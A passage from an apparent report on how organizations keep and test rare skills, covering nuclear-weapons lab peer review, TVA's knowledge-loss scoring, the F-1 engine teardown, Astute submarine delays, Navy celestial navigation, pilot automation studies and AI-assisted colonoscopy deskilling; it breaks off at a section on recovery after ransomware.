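A lighter system took over much of the checking. In 1995 President Clinton ordered an annual report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without testing, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. GAO reported in 2007 that one cycle took about 14 months and produced seven types of report. The three laboratory directors and the commander of the military's Strategic Command each gave their own judgment of every weapon type, including whether any problem required an underground test. The secretaries of energy and defense had to pass these reports on unaltered.

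Each year the system checks whether each warhead type still meets the standard it met when the laboratories first certified it, rather than certifying it afresh. Agnew and colleagues urged the laboratories to give staff the resources and incentives to look for possible failures, and wrote that success meant "accurate certification, not necessarily favorable certification".

The main safeguard is the red team, which each director must appoint to challenge the laboratory's own assessment. Each team includes experts from the other two laboratories. Laboratory officials told GAO that red team members could interview staff without warning management, and that some were retired employees, which the officials thought made the teams more independent. The teams could find weak arguments in the evidence they received and ask why a measurement was missing, but they had no budgets of their own and could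 not run experiments or gather data.

In 2008, NNSA and the directors of the two design laboratories started a stronger check, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. A team at one laboratory assesses the other's warheads with its own methods and computer models, and reports directly to the director who asked for the review. Some current and former directors told the National Academies that the process worked because it had no winner or loser. Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, wrote that a red team and Livermore's independent assessors both briefed him in 2018 before he signed the annual letter to the president.

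The law also allows something very close to the original idea. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* lets the head of NNSA set up "dual validation teams" of experts from the laboratory that does not have the lead on a warhead. Each team must have access to all inspection and underground test data, do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. Congress moved the provision to a different part of the code in 2025, and it remains in force.

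Under the statute, directors "shall" use red teams, the cheaper check, in which experts challenge someone else's analysis. NNSA "may" create dual validation teams, in which experts produce their own analysis, but it is not required to.

In 2001 Livermore went further than reviewing and took on the job of refurbishing the nuclear part of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Its staff first had to review the design thoroughly and build a computer model that could reproduce the warhead's test history accurately enough. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times, and responsibility for the warhead passed to Livermore. The handover was close to a reconstitution drill with real consequences, because a new team had to show that it understood an inherited product, and the people who knew it best checked the result. It was much easier than re-deriving the design,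 however, because Livermore had access to the records and the original designers.

### What outside reviewers catch

The National Academies committee estimated in 2015 that each of the three laboratories took part in some 800 reviews of weapons systems or weapons science a year, about half of them entirely internal. That volume does not guarantee scrutiny, and the most telling example in the report is an error that internal reviewers missed. Sandia's staff had made a mathematical mistake in their work on a safety signal in a warhead's arming and firing system. An outside reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

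In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study it, and both laboratories adopted the method. Neither of these outsiders could have designed a warhead, but they helped because they had not absorbed the habits of weapon designers. The report lists unstated assumptions and ingrained practices among the risks that peer review reduces, since colleagues who share an assumption have trouble noticing it.

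Reviewers can do more when they are full peers with their own tools. The two design laboratories use different computer programs and physical models, so their staff tend to trust a result that both predict. When the predictions differ, they have to find out why, and the search has settled some long-standing disagreements about the properties of plutonium. A laboratory checking itself gets no such warning, because rerunning the same program gives the same answer even if it is wrong.

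The value of a second review depends on its independence from the first. Suppose each laboratory's analysis has a one in five chance of missing a certain defect. If the two analyses are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If both laboratories use the same program and the mistake is in that program, the chance stays near one in five, although the written record still shows two reviews. The National Academies reported a concern that staff moving between the laboratories, and official encouragement to share programs and methods, could erode this independence. It advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels.

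Two separate analyses can still both be wrong if they rely on the same old test data or the same beliefs about how materials age. The committee thought that a nuclear test would have revealed few, if any, of the problems in its examples, because a test shows that a weapon failed but not why. This argument is persuasive for a subtle error in a safety signal, but it does not show that reviews can fully replace testing, since the test that followed the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 exposed an aging effect that the designers had severely underestimated.

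Reviewers also cannot force anyone to act. The National Academies heard of one case in which an internal review found a deteriorating part, but the findings were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair. In other cases the Navy or Air Force declined fixes that reviewers suggested, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

Reviewing a design also exercises fewer skills than producing one. Agnew and colleagues warned in 2001 that current work did not exercise "end-to-end design, production and certification capabilities". They wanted refurbishments to end in products fit for the stockpile, and more intellectual competition between the laboratories. In 2015, the National Academies committee found there had been no full design competition for a new weapon in more than 20 years.

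The nearest attempt was the Reliable Replacement Warhead program of the 2000s, in which teams led by Los Alamos and Livermore produced rival designs for a warhead that would be easier to make and maintain. Each team criticized the other's design in a large meeting, which led to substantive improvements in both. But because this happened early in the process and in front of government officials, who were the customer, it left resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. Congress canceled the program before either team had engineered and manufactured a prototype, so the designers never learned whether a plant could have built their designs.

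## Programs that preserve knowledge as experts retire

The reviews at Los Alamos and Livermore depend on experts who will eventually retire. An organization that expects to lose its experts can record what they know, or it can give younger staff enough real work to become experts themselves. Recording can begin at once and requires little beyond the experts' time. Training younger staff requires a real project, and organizations often lose a skill because they have had no project that uses it.

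### Scoring jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company, began planning for a wave of retirements in 1999. According to its undated overview, *Knowledge Retention*, employees were nearly 47 years old on average, and TVA expected to lose 30 to 40 percent of them within five years. Earlier job cuts had removed many of the understudies who would have learned from those leaving. TVA used a voluntary questionnaire to ask employees when they planned to retire, which few employers did, and about 80 percent answered.

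*Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) explains how TVA turned the answers into scores. Each employee has a retirement factor, from 5 for someone leaving in the current or next fiscal year down to 1 for someone at least six fiscal years away. A manager then chooses a position risk factor. A 5 means the knowledge is critical, undocumented and specific to the site, no replacement is ready, and a newcomer would need three to five years of training and experience. A 1 means TVA could easily hire someone with the same skills. TVA multiplies the two factors, and a result of 20 or more requires an immediate plan with due dates.

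One mechanical engineer at TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant was an expert in T-Pipe, pipe-analysis software that no other site used. The engineer was about to retire, so the retirement factor was 5. A few colleagues knew part of the work, so the position risk factor was 4. Multiplying the two factors gave a total of 20.

The consultant who wrote the plan in November 2003 estimated that a trained engineer could learn the software in about six months, but would need at least two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. TVA therefore asked the expert to assemble a reference library and mentor replacements, who took courses and did supervised tasks. They finished the plan in early 2006, a little over two years after it began.

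Sequoyah scored all 851 of its permanent employees. By 2005 only four were in the top band, and 699 (82 percent) were in the lowest. This sorting may be the method's greatest benefit, since no plant could interview and shadow 851 people.

The formula can underrate the risk in the jobs that are hardest to fill. Someone with a position risk factor of 5 who plans to leave in the fourth fiscal year scores 15, which calls only for thinking ahead about the vacancy. The score rises to 20 a year later, when at most three fiscal years remain, although by TVA's own definition a replacement needs three to five. Someone equally hard to replace who has no plans to retire scores 5, in the lowest band, but could still fall ill suddenly or take a better job. Sequoyah's managers evidently saw this problem, because their next step in 2005 was to write plans for the five employees on site with a position risk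 factor of 5.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spread TVA's method. Its 2017 guide, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, uses scales almost identical to TVA's and recommends a plan for anyone with a position risk factor of 5, whatever their retirement date. It warns that managers tend to rate strong performers as having unique knowledge, and advises a plant's management team to review the ratings together. Eskom, South Africa's power company, also scores positions and likely departures under its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

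The IAEA pairs this scoring of individuals with a chart that compares the skills each unit needs with the people who have them. In its example, a unit needs three people who understand instruments and controls but has none. Scoring the existing staff would not reveal this gap, because there is no departing expert to score.

### Interviews and archives

After TVA identifies a high-scoring employee, it interviews that person and their supervisor. Some questions cover facts, such as where to find spare parts or whom to call for a quick decision. Others cover patterns, including sounds or readings that might seem to indicate a problem but are routine. Staff then rate each piece of knowledge by its importance, its rarity and how hard it would be to recover.

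Plant managers worried about losing "Ron", a systems engineer, until they found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well. "Byron", a steamfitter, was harder to replace. He could judge the corrosion inside a feedwater pipe by tapping it with a particular wrench and listening. TVA asked him to coach several colleagues and kept a video of him at work. A video can show where to tap, but learners also need someone to tell them whether they have judged a pipe correctly. TVA's overview does not report whether Byron's colleagues could find corroded pipes without him, which a simple trial on pipes of known thickness would have shown.

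Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a tool for searching its classified weapons documents, in the Spring 2026 issue of its magazine. The team first interviewed weapons experts and charted how the main concepts were related, so that staff could link each document to the chart. The team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents. Older text-recognition software misread many pages, which led to poor indexing.

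In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. Researchers can now ask questions of a chatbot that searches more than two million documents and answers with results from them. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, thinks human cataloguing would be better but accepts that it is impossible at this scale. Without Terrier, staff in a drill would have to search a collection that no person has ever fully indexed, so the organizers should let them use it.

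The archive includes production records from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The head of the laboratory's data division writes that Rocky Flats workers documented every process in detail and that the records help today's staff make better decisions. Los Alamos now makes pits itself, so its staff can compare the records with their own results. The comparison matters because a search tool finds only what somebody wrote down, and written records were not enough to reproduce FOGBANK. The magazine also stresses mentoring to pass on lessons that manuals and databases do not contain.

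### Counting plans and interviews

TVA planned to judge its program partly by "outcome" indicators, meaning steady or better performance despite the departures. Its overview reports only preliminary results, which suggested that the process directed attention to the most serious risks. The count of more than 2,000 positions assessed measures how much work TVA did, not whether successors could do the jobs.

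Sequoyah's figures are more detailed but should be read with similar care. The plant identified ten high-priority employees in 2003, and six later left the list. Two retired after TVA had "captured" their knowledge. The other four had postponed retirement, which lowered their scores without anybody learning anything. The closest thing to a test in the T-Pipe plan was a qualification card that the replacement had to complete under a mentor.

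The IAEA's guide has the same limitation. It suggests that a program might count as successful if the organization fulfills more than 80 percent of its retention plans, and most of the guide's other indicators are counts of interviews, reports or visits to a database. A plant could meet the 80 percent target even if its plans failed to pass on the skill.

In a 2025 report on measurement, the IAEA wrote that a company's general performance figures often gave no clear sign of declining knowledge until the lack of it had already disrupted the work, and even then did not show how. One useful indicator, among the many it suggested, is the number of jobs that staff delayed, canceled or got wrong because nobody with the critical knowledge was available. This number measures real harm, but only after the fact, and it can stay at zero for years if nobody needs the skill. A drill could produce the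 same information before the harm occurs.

The broadest attempt to link such programs to results relies on weak data. In a 2010 survey for the IAEA, de Grosbois gathered responses covering 124 of the world's 204 nuclear plant organizations. Managers rated both their knowledge practices and their plant's effectiveness, so an optimistic manager would tend to score high on both. Reactors in the sample also performed better than the rest, averaging 3.79 percent higher output relative to capacity. An association in these data could mean that good knowledge practices improve a plant, or that well-run plants have time for such practices.

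Recording may still work better than this evidence can show. Its benefits often come very late, as the IAEA pointed out in 2022, and when good notes prevent a disaster, there is no event to count. But TVA and the IAEA could easily have gotten stronger evidence by asking successors to do the departing expert's hardest tasks while the expert was still there to judge the results.

### The Stockpile Responsiveness Program

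American weapons laboratories have a legal duty to keep practicing the skills needed to create nuclear weapons. Refurbishing old warheads uses only some of those skills. Congress set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 and made it national policy to "continually exercise all capabilities" needed to conceive, design, engineer, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons.

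A complete exercise would take a new or different design through development to at least a prototype. Scheber (2025) argues in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure* that the laboratories have not done this for decades, and that NNSA's annual reports mention the program without listing specific actions. LaGraffe (2025), in *NNSA Defense Programs Updates*, a set of slides by an NNSA official, does list "Establishing a Commercial Flight Capability" among the program's accomplishments. But flight testing is only one stage of the path that Congress described, and practising it would not show managers whether the laboratories and plants could complete the whole path.

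Scheber wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group, and wants the country to expand warhead production and be ready to resume nuclear testing within two years. His argument about skills does not depend on those goals. Designers now rely heavily on computer simulations, and a newcomer who rarely compares a prediction with a physical result may not learn where the simulations go wrong. A 2015 assessment that Scheber co-wrote quotes an experienced designer as saying, "The codes always lie." The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had similar trouble judging their own predictions.

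These experiments stop short of a nuclear explosion. In a hydrodynamic test, staff detonate mock warhead parts, with another metal in place of plutonium, and take X-ray images as the metal flows. Subcritical experiments use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. One experienced designer thought the laboratories should run about 12 hydrodynamic tests a year. They ran four in fiscal year 2013 and seven in 2014. Scheber counts four in 2023, but only at the main Los Alamos facility, so that figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

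Feedback can be slow, as examples from Los Alamos's own magazine show. The team behind Hydrodynamic Test 3681 started work in 2017 and took eight years to carry it out. In September 2025 another Los Alamos team used a proton beam to make a time-lapse film of plutonium responding to an explosion, the first at that facility since 2007. Staff on such projects learn to overcome obstacles, but they get few chances to make a prediction, see it fail and make a better one.

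More experiments would probably help, although the case for them is also based on how many are run. Neither Scheber's paper nor the 2015 findings it repeats compares designers who have run many experiments with those who have run few. The laboratories could have each designer record a prediction and a margin of error before every test, then check whether predictions improve with experience and whether newer staff are overconfident.

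Practice is best tested by making something that must pass inspection. Rocky Flats stopped producing pits in 1989, and the government moved the work to Los Alamos. According to NNSA, staff there made the first stockpile-qualified pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in 2024. Scheber nevertheless wrote in 2025 that the country had no operational capability to produce pits. Both can be true because one acceptable pit shows that the staff can do the work, while the law requires a capacity of at least 80 a year. In 2015, NNSA planned to make 50 to 80 a year at Los Alamos by 2023. It now expects to make at least 30 a year there by 2028, with the rest to come from a second site in the mid-2030s.

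### Taking apart the F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. NASA had kept excellent records of the engine, but production ended around 1970, and the factory workers and suppliers moved on. In 2012, when NASA was considering new boosters for its next large rocket, a small group of engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, most of them too young to have seen the F-1 fly, set out to understand it.

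In *How NASA Brought the Monstrous F-1 "Moon Rocket" Engine Back to Life* (Ars Technica, 2013), Lee Hutchinson reported that NASA had not lost the plans, contrary to popular belief, but that the surviving documents did not fully describe the engines. Designers in the 1960s had worked quickly, repeatedly testing and changing parts. Workers had then built each engine largely by hand, making small adjustments that nobody recorded in the drawings, so two engines with the same drawings could differ.

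The team took a stored engine apart and scanned the pieces to build a three-dimensional computer model. In January 2013 they also fired a gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, on a test stand at Marshall. The generator came from an engine kept by the Smithsonian and produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust by itself. Modern instruments let the team take measurements that the original designers could not.

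By 2012, many of the builders had died or had long forgotten the adjustments they made, so stored hardware filled gaps that no interview program could have filled. Samples of the original ingredients might have done the same for FOGBANK. A scan shows the shape that a welder achieved, but a later team still has to work out how to achieve it.

The project took about a year from the first work on the engines to the test firings, and probably cost little by rocket standards because NASA already had the test stand and the staff. The team showed that they could understand an old engine and run one refurbished part of it, but they did not make a new engine or fire a complete one. The tests therefore could not show that NASA and its contractors were able to produce the F-1 again. Two companies, Dynetics and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, proposed an updated version with far fewer parts, which would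 have avoided much of the lost handwork, but NASA did not build it.

### The gap before the Astute submarines

Britain's trouble with the Astute submarines is better evidence about practice because the country had to deliver a working product. The IAEA similarly notes that some countries that stopped building nuclear plants lost specialized construction skills, which are slow and expensive to regain.

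Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered the first three Astute attack submarines in 1997, eleven years after ordering the first of the previous class, the Vanguard. By then designers had retired or found other work, and employment at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness, in northwest England, had fallen from well over 10,000 to a few thousand. The ministry had also cut its own technical staff and given the contractor more responsibility for the design. Britain still had the yard, its records, some experienced people and a fleet of working submarines.

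Officials first thought of Astute as an improved version of an existing class. But the new boat needed a larger reactor and therefore a larger hull, which made the work much closer to a new design than they had expected. The yard also had to learn to use three-dimensional design software. *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, 2011), a study for the research organization RAND, traced many of the later problems to the long gap and to the ministry's withdrawal from design work.

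By 2002 the program was in serious trouble. In early 2003 the ministry and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, renegotiated the contract, with the ministry agreeing to add about £430 million and the company about £250 million. They also brought in General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American shipbuilder that had recently designed the Virginia class. Its staff helped with the design software and detailed drawings and helped plan construction, and some worked at Barrow.

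The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Astute* in August 2010, about five years after it was originally due to enter service. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2009 that the first three boats were 57 months behind schedule and £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. The overruns had causes other than lost skill. The original price was too optimistic, the contract gave the builder risks it could not manage, and construction started before the design was mature. But as with FOGBANK, the lack of recent experience probably contributed to the bad planning, because people who had just designed a submarine would have been more likely to notice that the schedule was unrealistic.

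Britain could pay for help from experienced American submarine designers because the United States, a close ally, had kept them working on one class after another. Britain needed this help even though it had records from the Vanguard program. An organization could not count on similar help if the skills it needed existed nowhere else, or only at a competitor.

The United States soon faced its own gap, with the design of the Virginia class finished and no new submarine to follow it. For an earlier RAND study, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), Schank and another team modeled the options and advised the Navy either to start the next design early and stretch it out, or to keep more designers than it currently needed. Both options cost money during the gap, and the estimated savings from keeping designers in practice are forecasts from a workforce model, not measured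 results.

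## Celestial navigation and other skills tested with the automation off

Navigators and pilots, unlike submarine designers with nothing to design, can fall out of practice while working every day, because automatic equipment now does much of the job. The US Navy let navigation by the stars lapse almost completely and has been bringing it back since 2011.

A navigator finds a ship's position from the stars with a sextant, an accurate clock and an almanac. At any moment each star is directly above one point on the Earth, which the almanac lists. The sextant measures the star's angle above the horizon. As Kruse explains in *Celestial Navigation*, that angle depends on the ship's distance from the point beneath the star. A star directly overhead stands at 90 degrees, and one degree lower for every 60 nautical miles of distance. A star at 50 degrees puts the ship somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical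 miles from the point. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is where the two cross. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves a circle by one nautical mile. One Naval Academy instructor said a skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, and another said even a skilled one may be off by several. GPS is accurate to within a few meters.

### How the Navy dropped the skill and restored it

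Reports differ on when the Navy gave up celestial navigation, mainly because it did so in stages. In the mid-1990s it first stopped inspecting ships for the skill and removed it from the exams of quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help to navigate, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. In 1998 the Naval Academy, which trains future officers, cut its required course after a review found it outdated. AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* adds that some lessons continued for a few years. The Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), dates the Academy's cut to 2006, which was probably when those remaining lessons ended. The Navy also stopped all fleet training in celestial navigation that year.

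Celestial navigation training for ship navigators returned in 2011, and the Academy resumed lessons in the summer of 2015. The date for enlisted sailors is less clear. *Written in the Stars*, from the military's news service, DVIDS, gives 2015 as the date for the quartermasters' school, but a Navy spokeswoman said in October 2015 that the enlisted program was still a year away. Two Navy navigators, Walter O'Donnell and Caroline Stanton Chlaupek, say basic lessons for new quartermasters and junior officers returned in 2017. Most likely the Navy decided in 2015 to bring the lessons back and needed about two more years to get them into its schools.

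In Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of Navy training, explained that the Navy had dropped celestial navigation because officers needed the time to learn a complex new system of electronic charts. That system later became easier to use, which freed some time, and the military grew more worried about losing GPS. Instructors also had more ordinary failures in mind. In *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, one told HeraldNet about a voyage on which flooded generators cut power to the whole ship.

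The Navy had much more to work from than the FOGBANK team did. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, and the textbooks and almanacs gave a complete method. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared his materials with Annapolis. A retired captain had also set up a foundation in the 1980s to keep the old practitioners in touch in case the country needed teachers quickly, but it disbanded in 2002. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak, and he said it closed because they had "all passed away".

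### Three hours of lessons

The Academy restored celestial navigation in 2015 as three hours of instruction within a broader navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. AP reported that students would not be skilled with sextants, and one instructor described the lessons as "baby-stepping". A student told HeraldNet that learning to use a sextant at sea could take a whole year of classes.

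The merchant fleet sets a more demanding standard. To pass the test in Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *NVIC Method*, a candidate must measure the heights of three stars during a single twilight, each to within two-sixtieths of a degree, or about two nautical miles. Three hours of theory would not prepare many people for that. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year did get some practice on summer cruises in small vessels, but the lessons alone only taught officers that the method existed and helped them learn the rest faster, without enabling them to find a ship's position. That would shorten a later rebuild, but an organization would be wrong to count those officers as a backup for GPS.

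### Five days on the USS *Essex*

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex* sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego using celestial navigation. Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell, who taught navigation at the Navy's school for surface officers, led the voyage and describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025). They banned every navigation aid that used electricity, including GPS, electronic charts and the Navy's software for celestial calculations.

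The crew had prepared for months. On two earlier ocean crossings, Chlaupek had them plot their position on paper and compare it with GPS. During the test, GPS stayed on in a separate control room, whose staff had orders to step in if the ship strayed 10 nautical miles from its planned track, as DVIDS's *Stars Guide Essex Home* (2022) reported. This made a full-scale drill safe enough for the captain to approve and let the organizers measure every error exactly.

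The ship ended the first day five nautical miles off track. It stayed within two for the rest of the voyage, and by San Diego the team was plotting within one. The two leaders spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, including three to four hours of arithmetic. Star sights need a visible horizon, so the team routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and clouds twice extended the gap beyond 15 hours. A ship that steers one degree off course at 16 knots for 12 hours ends up more than three nautical miles to one side, and its crew cannot detect the error until morning.

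The drill did not fully isolate its navigators from GPS. Navy regulations require a ship to log its position, and the quartermaster on watch, who also kept one of the two paper plots on the bridge, did this by reading coordinates from a GPS display in the chart room. DVIDS reported that the bridge team never received the logged position, and the first day's error suggests that they were not using it. Still, the organizers of the Nth Country Experiment, who were stricter about leaks of information, would have given the log to somebody else.

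The voyage is also weak evidence about other ships, because the *Essex* had a navigator who proposed the test, a captain willing to take the risk and a leading instructor on board. The destroyer USS *Porter* made a similar Atlantic crossing in 2023, also after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest.

### What the Navy requires now

Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the course for ship navigators whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had. Most admitted that it was the first duty they dropped to make time for paperwork. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine said that the Coast Guard's largest ships also had to "maintain proficiency", but that most sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers.

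O'Donnell and Chlaupek want captains to collect the daily checklist at noon. That would help, but a completed checklist shows only that somebody did the exercise. A ship could also record the distance between each star fix and the GPS position, which would take almost no effort and show whether its crew was getting better or worse.

The requirements have tightened since. According to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the navigators' course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven by summer 2026, and the commander of the surface fleet has ordered every ship on an open-ocean crossing to practice celestial navigation. The department credits the longer course with a 17 percent increase in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students, though this figure does not measure how accurately graduates navigate at sea.

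Interference with satellite signals has made practicing these skills more urgent. Jamming drowns out the signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. In June, Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) described both as rife in some parts of the world. The magazine's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reported that in October Britain's government advised the maritime sector to plan for such disruption and practice the alternatives.

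Jamming blanks the screen, so the crew knows to get out the sextant, but spoofing shows a plausible false position that the crew will notice only if somebody is already checking it by other means. Even then, a fix accurate to 1.5 miles will catch only a large deception. O'Donnell told the department that students who start with manual methods can look at the electronic chart and say "that doesn't look right".

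The Navy is also responding with more automation. Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reported that Navy engineers had demonstrated a drone that can navigate and land on ships without GPS or a pilot. Such equipment could reduce the need for sextants, but it would also give crews another reason not to practice with them.

### Checking officers who had already qualified

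In 2017 two U.S. Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Early the next year the Navy tested whether its junior officers could handle a ship. The school for surface officers randomly selected 164 who had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the bridge during a watch. U.S. Pacific Fleet said the check consisted of a written test and simulator scenarios. Three inspectors from outside the chain of command judged each officer.

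School officials had no concerns about 27 officers (16 percent), some concerns about 108 (66 percent) and significant concerns about 29 (18 percent). GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) reports that the officials thought those 29 probably should not have held the qualification, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship-driving. *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*, in Stars and Stripes, reports that many officers also failed to show "critical thinking and decision-making skills" when the simulated ship was in danger.

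Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the Pacific surface force, told The Washington Times (2018) that the review had deliberately tested the least experienced officers and that the results were what he expected. The officers were inexperienced, but the Navy had already authorized them to take charge of a ship. Each captain decided who qualified, without a common standard of proficiency. In one of GAO's group discussions, officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea.

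The checks cannot show that skills had declined, because the Navy had no comparable results from earlier years. Many of the officers may never have learned the skills properly. GAO's account also gives no sign that the inspectors switched off the normal bridge equipment, so the checks tested whether officers had the skills their certificates listed, not how they would cope without automation.

The school later gave the same check to 18 students from a new pilot course who had no experience at sea, and some outperformed officers with more than a year at sea. The students had just trained in simulators, which may have helped them on a simulator test. In 2019 another 38 officers did no better than the original group, but they too had trained before the Navy improved its courses. The Navy planned to stop using the check after 2021. GAO recommended making it routine, because only repeated checks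 could show whether the new training worked, and the Navy agreed.

### Airline pilots without the computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and switched off the automation one system at a time. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, and all 16 remembered thorough early training in flying by hand and navigating from radio beacons.

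The pilots had kept their manual flying skills fairly well. In the most basic condition, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced this way. During arrival, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, and they missed their assigned course once. The differences in this phase were not statistically significant.

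Unexpectedly, when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but on only 2 of 32 with everything off. Casner and colleagues suspected, from similar errors during arrival, that the automatic throttle caused trouble when pilots used it without the autopilot. A test with part of the automation off can therefore be harder than one with all of it off, and organizers who try only one version may misjudge both.

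The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of flying. Without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft and steers it from point to point, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing with no significant navigational error. Nearly all could still tune the old radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

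The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed a problem with a faulty altimeter, but 12 of the 16 followed it off their assigned altitude, although a correct one was in view elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading became false, all but one pilot triggered the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

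The study has no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so on its own it cannot prove that the pilots had lost any skills. Well-practiced pilots might also have been unable to handle the airspeed failure. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out instructions but offered no advice, which made the task harder than it would be on a real flight.

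A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, strengthens the case that pilots lose skills through forgetting. Its pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They kept their well-learned control of the aircraft but became much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. Together the two studies suggest that people lose the ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose a fault long before they lose practiced movements. Even those movements benefit from practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 airline pilots and found that practice and training had a significant effect on flying from basic instruments.

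Casner and colleagues also asked pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggested that pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the computer does. But the correlation, which came from 16 pilots, could equally mean that less attentive pilots navigate worse in any cockpit. The researchers also doubted whether people can learn to watch a system closely when it almost never fails.

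### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

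Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing their unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at every center, though by very different amounts.

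The decline was quick and worrying for an experienced group, but the study's design leaves room for other causes. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed in those months could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

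The timing of the help may matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with such software later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study is weak evidence because it covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. But it is compatible with the Polish result, since beginners may learn from software that marks what they missed, while experts who come to expect the marks may search less carefully.

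A hospital could separate these explanations by introducing the software at some centers months before others, in random order, and testing every doctor without it throughout the trial. This would measure lasting changes in a doctor's skill, whereas trials of programmers with and without AI usually measure how much the tool helps with the current task.

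## Rebuilding companies after NotPetya and ransomware

The navigators and pilots in those tests gave up only one kind of equipment, but a destructive cyberattack can disable almost every computer an organization owns, including the ones its staff would use for repairs. These attacks usually use ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Some attackers also wipe servers to make recovery harder, and some programs that look like ransomware are designed only to destroy data.

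### Why the backups can fail too

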